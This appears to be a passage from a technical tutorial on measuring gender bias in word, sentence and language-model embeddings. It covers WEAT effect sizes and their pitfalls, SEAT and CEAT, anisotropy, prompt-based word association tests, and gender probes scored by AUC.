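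Those counts come from *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023). To test the problem directly, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words in Wikipedia, which keeps every word's frequency but destroys its context, and trained new embeddings on the result. Shuffling removes any gender stereotypes from the text, so the scores should show no pattern. Yet words with more than about 10,000 occurrences scored as strongly male on average with both word2vec and GloVe. Rare words scored as female with GloVe and slightly male with word2vec.

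In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) randomly deleted sentences containing "he" until about 10,000 occurrences of the word were left, without altering the remaining sentences. The count of "she" barely changed. Random deletion should not alter which words "he" tends to appear with, but the GloVe scores changed so much that "war" and "battle" came out more female than "hostess". With FastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses parts of words, every word they scored leaned female once "he" was rare enough.

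These experiments score individual words, whereas a WEAT compares two target sets, so a shift that affects both sets equally cancels out. But the shift depends on how common the target words are, and if the career words are much more common than the family words, part of the measured difference may come from frequency. The simplest precaution is to choose target sets with similar frequencies and publish the counts for all four lists. Anyone who has the training text can also repeat the shuffling experiment with their own lists.

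Analysts can also measure association from word counts instead of the embedding, using the log ratio behind RIPA with the full lists of male and female words in place of "man" and "woman". In the shuffled text, this measure showed no clear dependence on frequency, only a slight male lean throughout. However, it cannot detect associations through shared neighbours, and it describes the text rather than the embedding. If the counts and the embedding disagree about a word, the analyst should check whether frequency or shared neighbours explain the difference before calling the result bias.

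### What the effect size hides

The effect size measures how consistently the scores differ between the two target sets, not how large the difference is. However, people commonly read a larger effect size as more bias. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for measuring fairness in language processing, treats a large effect size as evidence of strong bias. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) treats larger effect sizes as a sign of a more biased embedding. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) still cites Cohen's thresholds for small, medium and large effects.

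Here are invented scores for the same eight words in two embeddings:

| | career words | family words | difference in means | effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| embedding 1 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 | 0.05, −0.05, −0.15, −0.25 | 0.200 | 1.33 |
| embedding 2 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.011, 0.010 | 0.010, 0.009, 0.009, 0.008 | 0.002 | 1.63 |

The difference is 100 times smaller in the second embedding, but the effect size is larger because the scores within each set are almost identical. A difference of 0.002 would hardly ever affect a search engine that ranks results by cosine. The 2017 maths and arts test had the same problem.

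The maximum of 2 distorts comparisons at the other end. Let r be the difference in means divided by the standard deviation within the sets. If the sets are of equal size, the effect size with the population standard deviation is

d = r / √(1 + r²/4)

| r | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| effect size | 0.89 | 1.41 | 1.79 | 1.96 |

As r grows from 4 to 10, the sets move much further apart relative to their spread, but the effect size rises by only 0.17. Two embeddings with effect sizes of 1.8 and 1.9 may therefore differ more than a reader would expect from those scores. The maximum effect size also depends on the sizes of the sets. For sets of m and n words, it is (m + n) / √(mn), which is 2 for equal sets but 2.31 for sets of 4 and 12 words.

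Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (2024), compared two selections of job titles in the language model DistilBERT. The scores of stereotypically male and female jobs were clearly separate in the smaller selection and nearly overlapped in the larger one, yet the larger selection had the higher effect size.

### When opposite leanings cancel out

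Averages can also hide associations completely. Suppose that an embedding has these scores:

| science words | score | arts words | score |
|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 0.10 | sculpture | 0.10 |
| biology | −0.10 | dance | −0.10 |

Each of the four words leans towards one gender, but both sets average zero, so the effect size is zero. It would also be zero if all four words leaned male and the two sets had the same average. WEAT only detects a difference between the two sets the analyst chose, and here the stereotyped differences are between words in the same set.

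Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, found this with occupations in BERT. "Footballer" and "bishop", tested against "hairdresser" and "sociologist", gave an effect size of 1.73. Replacing "sociologist" with "nurse", which had a more extreme score, dropped the effect size to −0.09. They attributed the drop to variation within the sets, but an effect size so close to zero also requires the two sets to have nearly the same average score. "Hairdresser" and "nurse" must therefore have been on opposite sides of the average for "footballer" and "bishop", and cancelled out.

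Schröder and colleagues (2024) set out two requirements for a bias score. Its range should not depend on the gender words, so that scores from different embeddings are on the same scale, and it should be zero only if every target word is equally similar to both genders. They prove that each of WEAT's two scores meets one requirement and fails the other.

| | same range in every embedding | zero only without any leaning |
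|---|---|---|
| association score of one word | no | yes |
| WEAT effect size, equal sets | yes | no |

The first row follows from the gender direction g that WEAT contains, the average male vector minus the average female one. For vectors scaled to length 1,

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, g) × |g|

The cosine can be at most 1, so the score can be at most |g|. If the male and female words lie far apart in one embedding and close together in another, a score of 0.05 can be modest in the first and nearly the maximum in the second. A score of zero, by contrast, always means that the word is equally similar to both sets on average. But this describes only the geometry, and unequal word frequencies can still push a neutral word's score away from zero.

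In the language models that Schröder and colleagues tested, |g| ranged from 0.198 for DistilRoBERTa to 1.123 for BERT-large. They also list 5.206 for XLNet, which cannot be right under their definition, because the averages of two sets of unit vectors can be at most 2 apart. The proof does not depend on these figures, but using them to convert scores from one model to another would be unwise.

The second row promises less than it seems to. Effect sizes from two embeddings share the range from −2 to 2, but the example with differences of 0.200 and 0.002 shows that a higher number on this scale can go with a much smaller difference. Schröder and colleagues themselves recommend WEAT for confirming that a stereotype exists, and advise against using it to measure how strong the stereotype is. A low effect size is therefore poor evidence that an embedding is unbiased or that debiasing has worked.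 (A classifier can sometimes still separate stereotypically male and female words after debiasing.)

Their 2021 paper proposes a replacement called SAME. It divides each association score by |g|, which gives the cosine with the gender direction, and then averages the absolute values so that opposite leanings cannot cancel. The ordinary average of the same cosines shows whether the words lean towards one gender, and their standard deviation shows how much the words differ from one another. This works well for the science and arts example. In practice, however, an average of absolute values is never exactly zero, because even random directions are not perfectly at right angles. The result should therefore be compared with a baseline from randomly chosen words.

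### Reporting the parts as well as the total

The ML-EAT of Wolfe and colleagues measures association at three levels of increasing detail. Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT effect size. Level 2 tests each target set separately, for example whether female names are closer to family words than to career words, without comparing them to male names. Level 3 gives the mean and standard deviation of the cosines for each of the four pairings of a target set with an attribute set.

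For the three gender tests of 2017, the first two levels look like this, with an asterisk for results that were statistically significant:

| test | level 1 | level 2, first target set | level 2, second target set |
|---|---|---|---|
| male / female names, with career and family words | 1.81* | male names: 0.31 | female names: −1.39* |
| maths / arts, with male and female words | 1.05* | maths: 0.38 | arts: −0.33 |
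| science / arts, with male and female words | 1.23* | science: 0.83* | arts: −0.05 |

In the first test, only the association between female names and family is significant. In the science test, science leans male and the arts lean neither way. In the maths test, neither subject has a significant association, but the difference between them is significant. Level 1 alone would make these three results look alike.

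The extra levels matter most when researchers track bias over time. Wolfe and colleagues ran the maths and arts test on embeddings of books from each decade since the 1810s. The level 1 effect size fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s. At level 2, however, neither maths nor the arts had a significant association in any decade from the 1940s onwards. These results don't establish that an old stereotype returned, though a real shift remains possible because a test with so few gender words can miss a real association.

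Level 2 is more sensitive than level 1 to differences in word frequency. If "he" is much more frequent than "she" and this pushes all the target words in one direction, the shift cancels at level 1 but remains at level 2, so it is best to report both. Level 3 can also show whether all vectors point in nearly the same direction, a common problem with language model embeddings.

### Checks to run

Association scores can depend on the choice of words, so researchers should repeat the test with at least two other published word lists for each concept, and with singular and plural forms where they exist. They should report the lowest and highest results as well as the main one. If the sign changes, the embedding has no stable association that these lists can measure.

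Bootstrapping all four word lists, as the R-universe software does, and leaving out one word at a time both show how much a score depends on the chosen words. The eight-word example from the previous section had an effect size of 1.63. Leaving out single target words gives values between 1.57 and 1.89, so no single word is responsible for the result. The value is highest without "cousins", a family word with a male score that lowers the effect size considerably. The male and female words need the same leave-one-out check.

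**Raw differences.** It is best to report the difference in mean association scores next to the effect size, along with the four average cosines. There is no accepted threshold for a difference that matters, but the difference can be compared with the spread of scores across the rest of the vocabulary. In the embedding that Zhang and colleagues used, word scores had a standard deviation of 0.053. Compared with that, the eight-word example's difference of 0.13 is large and a difference of 0.002 is negligible. This comparison is rough because they used one gender pair at a time, so it is better to calculate the standard deviation for one's own embedding and word lists.

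Listing the association score of every target word, preferably with its frequency, takes one line of code and would have exposed the science and arts words whose scores cancelled. The list also shows whether a low effect size comes from scores near zero or from large scores with opposite signs. A comparison between embeddings should first divide each score by |g| and use only words that all the embeddings contain.

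## Association tests for sentences, images and language models

WEAT needs one fixed vector per word. In contextual models such as BERT, a word's vector changes with the surrounding text, and many current systems embed whole passages or images. The WEAT formula still works on the vectors these systems produce, but the analyst has to choose what text to put around each word and which of the model's vectors to use.

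The choice of vector can strongly affect the results. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a new vector for each token at every layer. To get one vector for a sentence, an analyst can average the token vectors, take the last one, or use the vector of the special token that BERT adds at the start. For a word split into several pieces, the analyst has to choose which piece to use. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several options on Llama 3.1 by predicting how pleasant people find a word. Predictions from the last piece of each word correlated with human ratings at 0.87, compared with 0.37 for the first piece. Llama reads from left to right, so the first piece's vector contains no information about the rest of the word.

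### SEAT: words in template sentences

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put each test word into short sentences with little meaning of their own, such as "This is Amy" and "Amy is here". They then ran WEAT on the sentence vectors and called the result the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). These are the effect sizes for male and female names with career and family words, with an asterisk for results that stayed significant at 0.01 after correction for multiple tests:

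| model | names alone | names in sentences |
|---|---|---|
| average of GloVe vectors | 1.81 | 1.74* |
| InferSent | 1.78 | 1.69* |
| GenSen | 1.84 | 1.63* |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.02 | 0.83* |
| ELMo | −0.45 | −0.38 |
| GPT | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| BERT | 0.21 | 0.08 |

An effect size of 0.83 has an asterisk here while one of 1.84 does not, because the number of items differs. The test has 16 names, which eight templates turn into 128 sentences. In the normal approximation from earlier, z = d × √N / 2, so an effect size of 0.83 gives a z of 1.7 with 16 items and 4.7 with 128. But the eight sentences about Amy are not independent evidence. A better permutation test would shuffle the names and keep all the sentences about each name together.

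May and colleagues warn against taking the table as evidence that ELMo, GPT and BERT were less biased than older models, and their control test suggests that the method can easily miss a gender stereotype. Flowers should be closer than insects to pleasant words in any reasonable model of English, but the test did not detect this association for single words. The effect sizes were −0.03 for ELMo, 0.20 for GPT and 0.22 for BERT, none of them significant.

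Similar tests also gave inconsistent results. The maths and science tests both use the arts for comparison, so they should roughly agree. In BERT, the sentence version gave a p-value of 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science. In GPT, the p-values were 0.89 for maths and 0.0001 for science. May and colleagues conclude that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence, and that even a positive result may not extend to other words and sentences.

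Sentences allow tests that single words cannot express. Psychologists have found that people rate women in stereotypically male jobs as less competent than men when the evidence of success is ambiguous. To test for this bias, May and colleagues compared sentences such as "Joan is an engineer" and "John is an engineer" with sentences calling the engineer competent or incompetent. After correction, only the versions with neutral templates gave significant results. Some models associated women's names with incompetence, but mentioning engineering did not reliably strengthen that association.

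The templates are a weak point because different templates give results that correlate little with each other, according to research cited by Orgad and Belinkov. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but used only the vector of the test word inside the sentence. According to *Mind Your Bias* (2022), a review of these methods, they did this to keep the rest of the sentence from confounding the score. This helps only partly, because in a contextual model the surrounding words also affect the test word's vector.

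### CEAT: many contexts instead of a few templates

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced templates with real sentences. Even with four sets of five words and only two sentences per word, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to pick one vector per word, each with its own effect size. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) estimates the distribution of these effect sizes.

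They collected sentences containing the test words from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014. For each sample, they drew one sentence per word at random and calculated a WEAT effect size from the resulting vectors. They repeated this 10,000 times and pooled the effect sizes dᵢ in a weighted average:

pooled effect size = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Vᵢ is the variance within sample i, and σ² is the variance between samples. If σ² is 0.2, two samples with effect sizes of 1.4 and 0.5 and within-sample variances of 0.2 and 0.8 have weights of 2.5 and 1. The pooled effect size is then 1.14, compared with a plain average of 0.95.

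In a standard meta-analysis, Vᵢ measures how uncertain each effect size is. Guo and Caliskan instead use the variance of the association scores, which is on a different scale and usually tiny. It would be about 0.007 in the earlier eight-word example. The weights are then almost equal, so the pooled effect size is close to a plain average.

These are the pooled results for the three gender tests:

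| test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| male / female names, career and family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| maths / arts, male and female terms | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| science / arts, male and female terms | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.26 | −0.16 |

Nine of the twelve results are in the stereotypical direction. The p-values add little, since most are below 10⁻³⁰, including the one for BERT's effect size of −0.07, because the standard error shrinks as the analyst draws more samples. If the effect sizes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error with 10,000 samples is 0.005, so an average of only 0.06 is twelve standard errors from zero. When Guo and Caliskan repeated their tests with 1,000 samples, five results were no longer significant, although every pooled effect size changed by less than 0.1.

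The choice of sentences matters even with this many. When all four models used the same sentences, BERT's career score fell from 0.92 to 0.41 and its science score changed sign, from −0.07 to 0.17. A report should therefore name the corpus and, when it compares models, use the same sentences for each.

Guo and Caliskan conclude that GPT-2 was the least biased of the four models, and suggest that vectors which depend more on context carry weaker general stereotypes. On the control tests, however, GPT-2 scored only 0.14 for flowers and insects, and −0.27 for musical instruments and weapons, which means that weapons were nearer to the pleasant words. It seems more likely that the test worked badly on GPT-2 than that the model associates weapons with pleasantness, and this could also explain its low bias scores.

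### Anisotropy

One likely reason is anisotropy, meaning most of a model's vectors point in similar directions. In some language models, two unrelated words can have a cosine similarity of 0.9, compared with about 0 in a static embedding.

Suppose that every vector consists of a shared part of length 3 and, at right angles to it, an individual part of length 1 that carries the meaning. The squared length of each vector is 10, so the cosine of two vectors is (9 + the inner product of their individual parts) / 10:

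| individual parts | cosine of those parts | cosine of the full vectors |
|---|---|---|
| identical | 1 | 1.0 |
| unrelated | 0 | 0.9 |
| opposite | −1 | 0.8 |

Differences in meaning can now move the cosine similarity only between 0.8 and 1. This alone would not change a WEAT effect size, because the difference in means and the standard deviation would both shrink tenfold. The effect size can change, however, if some words have more of the shared part than others, for example because of their frequency or their position in the sentence.

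Suppose the unit-length male vectors average 0.95 along the shared direction and the female vectors average 0.90. WEAT's gender direction then has a component of 0.05 along the shared direction. This component adds 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048 to the association score of a career word at 0.96 along the shared direction, and 0.045 to that of a family word at 0.90. The difference of 0.003 is unrelated to the words' meanings. It would be negligible in a static embedding, but if all the scores lie within a few thousandths of each other, it can produce a large positive or negative effect size.

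A common correction is to subtract the average vector of a large text sample from every vector before calculating cosines. In the example with the shared part of length 3, this restores the cosines to 1, 0 and −1. Researchers were still working on corrections in 2026, for example in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*. With any correction, running the flowers and insects test first takes little time, and a model that fails it should not get a gender score from the same method.

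### Images and image generators

An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, so photographs can replace words in the test. Some models put text and images in a shared space, which lets an analyst compare photographs of men and women with words for occupations. Choosing pictures raises the same problems as choosing templates, because a photograph shows clothes, age and a background as well as gender.

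Image generators convert the written prompt into vectors, which association tests can examine before the model generates an image. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied a multimodal association test to BLIP3-o and Harmon, two models that both interpret and generate images. The scores for the components that interpret text and images were close to zero, below 0.06 for BLIP3-o and below 0.05 for Harmon. Yet BLIP3-o had the worst score of seven such models for balancing gender, age and skin tone in its pictures when the prompt did not specify them.

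Further measurements showed that the imbalance grew at later stages, in the layer that passes vectors to the image decoder in BLIP3-o and during the first ten steps of drawing in Harmon. An association test measures bias only in the vectors it is run on, so a low score for a text encoder doesn't show that the whole generator is unbiased.

### Text-embedding models and hidden states

Many search engines now use text-embedding models, which convert a query or a passage into a single vector. SEAT suits these models well because the analyst can test the same vector that the search engine uses, without choosing a layer or token. Realistic text makes a better test input than template sentences such as "This is Amy". For a recruitment search, the targets could be CVs that are identical except for a male or female name, and the attributes could be the job queries that recruiters type.

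Whether to correct for anisotropy depends on the application. If a search engine ranks CVs by uncorrected cosine, the analyst should use the uncorrected cosines, however closely they bunch together. The analyst should compare the raw difference between male and female names with the typical gap in cosine between neighbouring search results. If that gap is 0.001, a difference of 0.003 could move a CV several places.

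Users of chatbots such as Claude normally cannot see the model's internal vectors, but researchers can read them in open-weight models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran a kind of association test on the hidden states (the vectors inside a model's layers) of four models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained a linear classifier to separate 25 pleasant from 25 unpleasant words and used its weights as a pleasantness direction. They then wrote descriptions of a person with twelve attributes, including gender, age and race, and measured how far the vector for "person" extended along that direction. They used this measure instead of cosines because of anisotropy.

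The score for a category such as gender has the same form as the WEAT effect size, with pleasantness in place of the association score. It measures whether one gender has more pleasant associations, not whether careers are more associated with men.

The researchers also asked each model to check its understanding of the description for stereotypes. Afterwards, the variance in pleasantness across all descriptions was 73% to 88% lower on average, depending on the model, which means the standard deviation fell by about half to two thirds. They report that scores for some categories nevertheless rose, and they interpret this as reflection amplifying certain biases. The standardisation could explain part of the rise. If the overall standard deviation halves while the gap between two groups shrinks by only 40%, the score for that category rises by 20%.

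### The Word Association Test: answers instead of vectors

When a model's vectors are not public, researchers can only test its written output. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a prompt-based test for this purpose in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. The test, now usually called the LLM Word Association Test, is based on the IAT and has a name similar to WEAT's, but unlike WEAT it doesn't use embeddings or cosine similarities.

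The prompt gives the model a shuffled list of words, half of them about careers and half about family, and two names, such as Ben and Julia. The model has to write one of the names after each word. The preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), defines the score as:

score = (family words given to Julia / all words given to Julia) + (career words given to Ben / all words given to Ben) − 1

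The bias score runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for a perfectly stereotypical answer and 0 for no pattern. In one test with school subjects, GPT-4 assigned "boy" to five of seven science subjects, including physics and engineering, and "girl" to five of seven humanities subjects. Each label received seven words, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

The preprint's worked example does not match this formula. In the example, the model assigns three of seven family words to Julia and six of seven career words to Ben, and the preprint reports 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. Julia would then have four words in total and Ben ten, so the formula gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The example divides by the number of words in each category instead of the number assigned to each name. Dividing by category size is preferable because it also works when the model assigns every word to the same name, which makes the printed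 formula divide by zero. The two versions agree whenever both names receive the same number of words.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes. All eight associated boys with science, though GPT-4 had shown almost no bias on conventional benchmarks. For instance, it correctly declined to pick a person 98% of the time when a question lacked the information needed to answer it.

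Later studies found the same contrast. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applied the method to seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, using positive and negative words in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most categories they paired "transgender" with the negative words more often than "cisgender".

Researchers often call what the test measures "implicit bias". Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, point out that for language models "implicit" describes the method, an indirect question, and not an unconscious mental process. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, treat such indirect prompts as a substitute for looking at a model's internal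 representations. That reading is generous, because the answers also depend on the instructions, on training that discourages offensive output and on the order of the words.

The format can exaggerate a weak preference. The model must choose one of the two names for every word, so a slight preference for Ben on each career word can produce a score of 1. The choices within one answer are also not independent, because each is influenced by the names already written. Once the model has assigned "salary" to Ben, it may assign "office" to him because the words are similar. A model that only grouped similar words, with no gender preference, would score near 1 in some runs and near −1 in others, so the test needs many runs with the words and names in random order.

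### How reasoning changes the score

Many language models can now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether this affects the Word Association Test. They used fifteen stereotypes, three of them about gender, and ran each test 50 times per model with reasoning and 50 times without. The average scores were:

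| without reasoning | with reasoning | score without | score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | same model, thinking on | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | same model, thinking on | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | same model, told to reason step by step | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning lowered the score by about 69% for the OpenAI and Claude models, and made no significant difference for Gemini or Llama. Of the fifteen tests, the one pairing gender with career and family words had the second-largest drop across all the models. The OpenAI comparison is the least controlled because GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so something other than reasoning may account for the drop. The Claude result is stronger evidence because the researchers only changed a setting. Newer models have replaced all of these, and since Claude and Gemini responded differently,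 it is hard to predict how a current model would respond.

Apsel and Jones then repeated the experiment with words such as "restore" and "cause", which people rate as neutral but tend to appear near pleasant and unpleasant words respectively. Reasoning had no significant effect in any model, so it does not seem to weaken word associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in the values that developers emphasise in training, which cover gender stereotypes but not the connotations of "restore". They did not analyse the reasoning text, so it is unclear whether the models recognised the test as one about stereotypes.

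Claude's score on the prompt-based Word Association Test fell from 0.589 to 0.181 when the thinking setting changed. The model's stored word vectors are the same with thinking on or off, so a WEAT on those vectors would give the same effect size in both cases. A report that uses the prompt-based test should state the reasoning setting and should not present the score as a measurement of the model's embeddings.

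## Training a gender classifier on embeddings and scoring it by AUC

Unlike an association test, which applies the same formula to every embedding, a probe learns from labelled examples which combination of a vector's numbers best predicts gender. It can therefore pick up patterns that no list of gender words would reveal. Its results are easy to misread because researchers use "gender classifier" for several different experiments.

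### Running the probe

Suppose a film service has a vector for each of 1,000 users and wants to know whether the vectors reveal gender. The analyst should take the vectors the recommender uses and get the gender labels from an independent source, such as what users entered when they signed up.

The next step is to divide the users into a training set and a held-out set. A classifier with hundreds of adjustable weights can fit almost any labels, so testing it on the training users would be meaningless. In one experiment in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, where only 30% of the sentences contained a gender cue, the AUC was about 1 on the training sentences but about 0.7 on new ones.

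Related items have to stay on the same side of the split. If "surgeon" is in the training part and "surgeons" is in the held-out part, the probe can classify the second word correctly just from its similarity to the first. Several texts about one person must also stay together, as must two sentences that differ only in "he" and "she". Five-fold cross-validation is a common way to use all the data. The analyst divides the groups of related items into five folds, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set.

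The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in a vector x by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(female) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Training searches for the weights w and the constant b that make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ log p(correct label) + λ|w|²

The sum is small when the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels. The term λ|w|², called regularisation, penalises large weights and makes the probe less likely to rely on quirks of a few training users. Some software uses C, the inverse of λ, and C = 1 is a common setting. Rescaling each of the vector's numbers to the same spread first helps, because otherwise the penalty affects them unequally. The analyst should choose λ and calculate the rescaling using only the training part.

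The probe then scores the held-out users, and the AUC is the share of man–woman pairs that it ranks correctly. With five-fold cross-validation, the analyst can pool the scores from all folds or average the AUCs of the folds. Averaging avoids comparing scores from different classifiers, but it requires a reasonable number of men and women in each fold.

An AUC of 0.55 may be due to chance. To check, the analyst shuffles the gender labels among the users, reruns the whole procedure, and repeats this a few hundred times. The p-value is the share of runs, including the real one, with an AUC at least as high as the real AUC. If several items belong to one person, the analyst should shuffle labels between people, not between items.

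For a single held-out set of m men and k women, there is also a formula. Without any gender information in the vectors, the AUC averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of

√[(m + k + 1) / (12mk)]

With 100 men and 100 women and no gender signal in the embeddings, the formula gives the AUC a standard deviation of 0.041, so an AUC of 0.55 would be unremarkable. Cross-validation makes the spread wider than the formula suggests. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* measured a spread 17% to 31% wider on artificial data with no signal. Analysts should not count repeated cross-validations of the same data as independent results. In the same experiment, doing so with five repetitions produced a false alarm in 22% to 32% of tests, when the intended rate was 5%.

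The AUC should have a confidence interval. The bootstrap can provide one, as it does for a WEAT, as long as it resamples whole groups of related items.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, used most of this procedure on stories and news items that twelve language models wrote about workers in 18 occupations. They converted each text into a vector of 1,024 numbers with the text-embedding model E5, and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the main character was female or male. All texts by one model about one occupation stayed in the same fold, and the intervals come from 2,000 random draws of these groups. They then deleted names and explicit gender terms from the texts and ran the probe again. These are the AUCs, with 200 texts in each row:

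| | full text | cues deleted | 95% interval, cues deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English stories | 0.999 | 0.634 | 0.555–0.713 |
| English news | 1.000 | 0.771 | 0.703–0.827 |
| French stories | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.988–0.999 |
| French news | 0.997 | 0.960 | 0.935–0.981 |
| Chinese stories | 0.994 | 0.674 | 0.601–0.744 |
| Chinese news | 0.988 | 0.646 | 0.573–0.717 |

The results for the full texts only confirm that the probe works, since the labels came from the same texts. The results after deleting names and gender terms are more informative. French adjectives agree with the character's gender, so many clues remained. For English stories, the interval runs from barely above chance to a fairly clear signal, and reporting only the AUC of 0.634 would hide that uncertainty.

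### Why AUC is often better than accuracy

*Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (Vassøy, Kille and Langseth, 2026) tests recommender systems on MovieLens film ratings from about 6,000 users, 28.3% of whom are in the smaller gender group. A probe that put everyone in the larger group would be right for 71.7% of users without using the vectors. AUC always compares one member of each group, so the sizes of the groups do not affect its expected value. The probe's AUC would be 0.5, because everyone would have the same score and every pair would be a tie.

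AUC does not depend on the proportion of women, which is also a weakness if someone wants to use the predictions. Suppose a probe correctly flags 80% of women and wrongly flags 20% of men at some cutoff. Among 1,000 users of whom 283 are women, about 61% of the flagged users are women. If only 50 of the 1,000 are women, the figure drops to 17%. The AUC is the same in both cases, but an advertiser who used the probe to find women would be wrong about a much larger share of the flagged users in the second.

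The AUC also does not show whom the probe can identify. If half of the women score above every man and the other half are indistinguishable from men, the AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A moderate shift in every woman's score can produce the same AUC, but the privacy risk is quite different, because in the first case the vectors reveal the gender of half the women with near certainty. A plot of each group's scores would show which case applies.

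It is better to report a held-out AUC below 0.5 unchanged. Vassøy and colleagues note that people usually treat an AUC of 0.4 as equivalent to 0.6, because the analyst can invert the predictions. But if the vectors contain no gender information, about half of all runs fall below 0.5 by chance, and inverting those runs pushes the average above 0.5.

### Three experiments that people call a gender classifier

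The labels determine what a probe measures. These three designs all produce an AUC, and all of them involve gender:

| design | training items | test items | what a high AUC shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender decoding | items with a known gender, such as users | other items with a known gender | the vectors contain information about gender |
| transfer | items with a known gender, such as "he" and "she" | neutral items, such as job titles | neutral items differ along the pattern that separates male from female items |
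| stereotype separation | neutral items in two stereotype groups | other neutral items from those groups | the two groups differ in some consistent way |

Transfer is the closest of the three to an association test. It needs an outside source, such as labour statistics, to classify job titles as stereotypically male or female. Without one, the analyst has no pairs to rank and can only report the scores.

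*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* ran all three designs on the same six language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. The probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on sentences with explicit gender words. On 160 sentences that described professions without mentioning gender, it ranked the female-dominated professions as more female with an AUC of 0.688 to 0.873, depending on the model. A new probe trained directly on the stereotype labels of those 160 sentences again reached an AUC of 1.0.

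The last result is weaker than it looks because the sentences covered only 16 professions, and the folds grouped sentences by the combination of profession and sentence frame. As described, this allows "nurse" to appear in both the training and the test data in different frames. The probe may have learned which professions were on the female list without learning anything that applies to other professions. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) avoided this problem in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* by gradually adding professions to the training data and always testing the probe on professions it had not seen.

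Confusing the gender of a writer's name with the gender associated with their writing style can change a study's conclusion. *It's How You Ask* (2026) trained probes on a language model's internal vectors to predict the gender of the name signed under a message and, separately, whether the message used a style associated with men or with women. The best accuracy was 71.7% for the name and 98.8% for the style. Either number could be described as "how well gender can be decoded", but the style probe would classify a woman's message as male if she wrote in a style associated with men.

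### Separating words after debiasing

The best-known example of stereotype separation is *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which tested whether two debiasing methods remove gender associations from word embeddings or only hide them from the usual measure. That measure is a word's projection onto the line from "she" to "he".

Hard debiasing, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, changes a finished embedding. For every word that is not gendered by definition, it subtracts the part of the vector that lies along the gender direction g, where g has length 1:

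w′ = w − (w · g) g

It also adjusts pairs such as "he" and "she" so that each neutral word is equally close to both. The other method, GN-GloVe, trains an embedding from scratch. Its training objective pushes male and female words apart in the last number of each vector, and keeps the rest of a neutral word's vector at right angles to the gender direction. Users can then drop the last number, which should contain most of the gender information.

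Gonen and Goldberg started with the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases in each embedding. They removed entries with capital letters, digits or punctuation, very long words, and words such as "mother" and "queen" that are gendered by definition. This left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. They labelled each word male or female by its projection in an embedding without debiasing. This was the original embedding for hard debiasing and an ordinary GloVe embedding trained on the same text for GN-GloVe.

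They first took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender and used k-means clustering to divide these 1,000 words into two groups without using the gender labels. Then they trained a classifier on 1,000 words, half male and half female, chosen at random from the 5,000 most gendered ones, and tested it on the remaining 4,000. The classifier was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which can draw curved boundaries between groups.

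| | clusters matching the labels | classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| before hard debiasing | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| after hard debiasing | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| ordinary GloVe | 100% | 98.65% |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6% | 96.53% |

With two equal groups, guessing would give about 50%. The clustering result is particularly striking because the algorithm had no labels to learn from.

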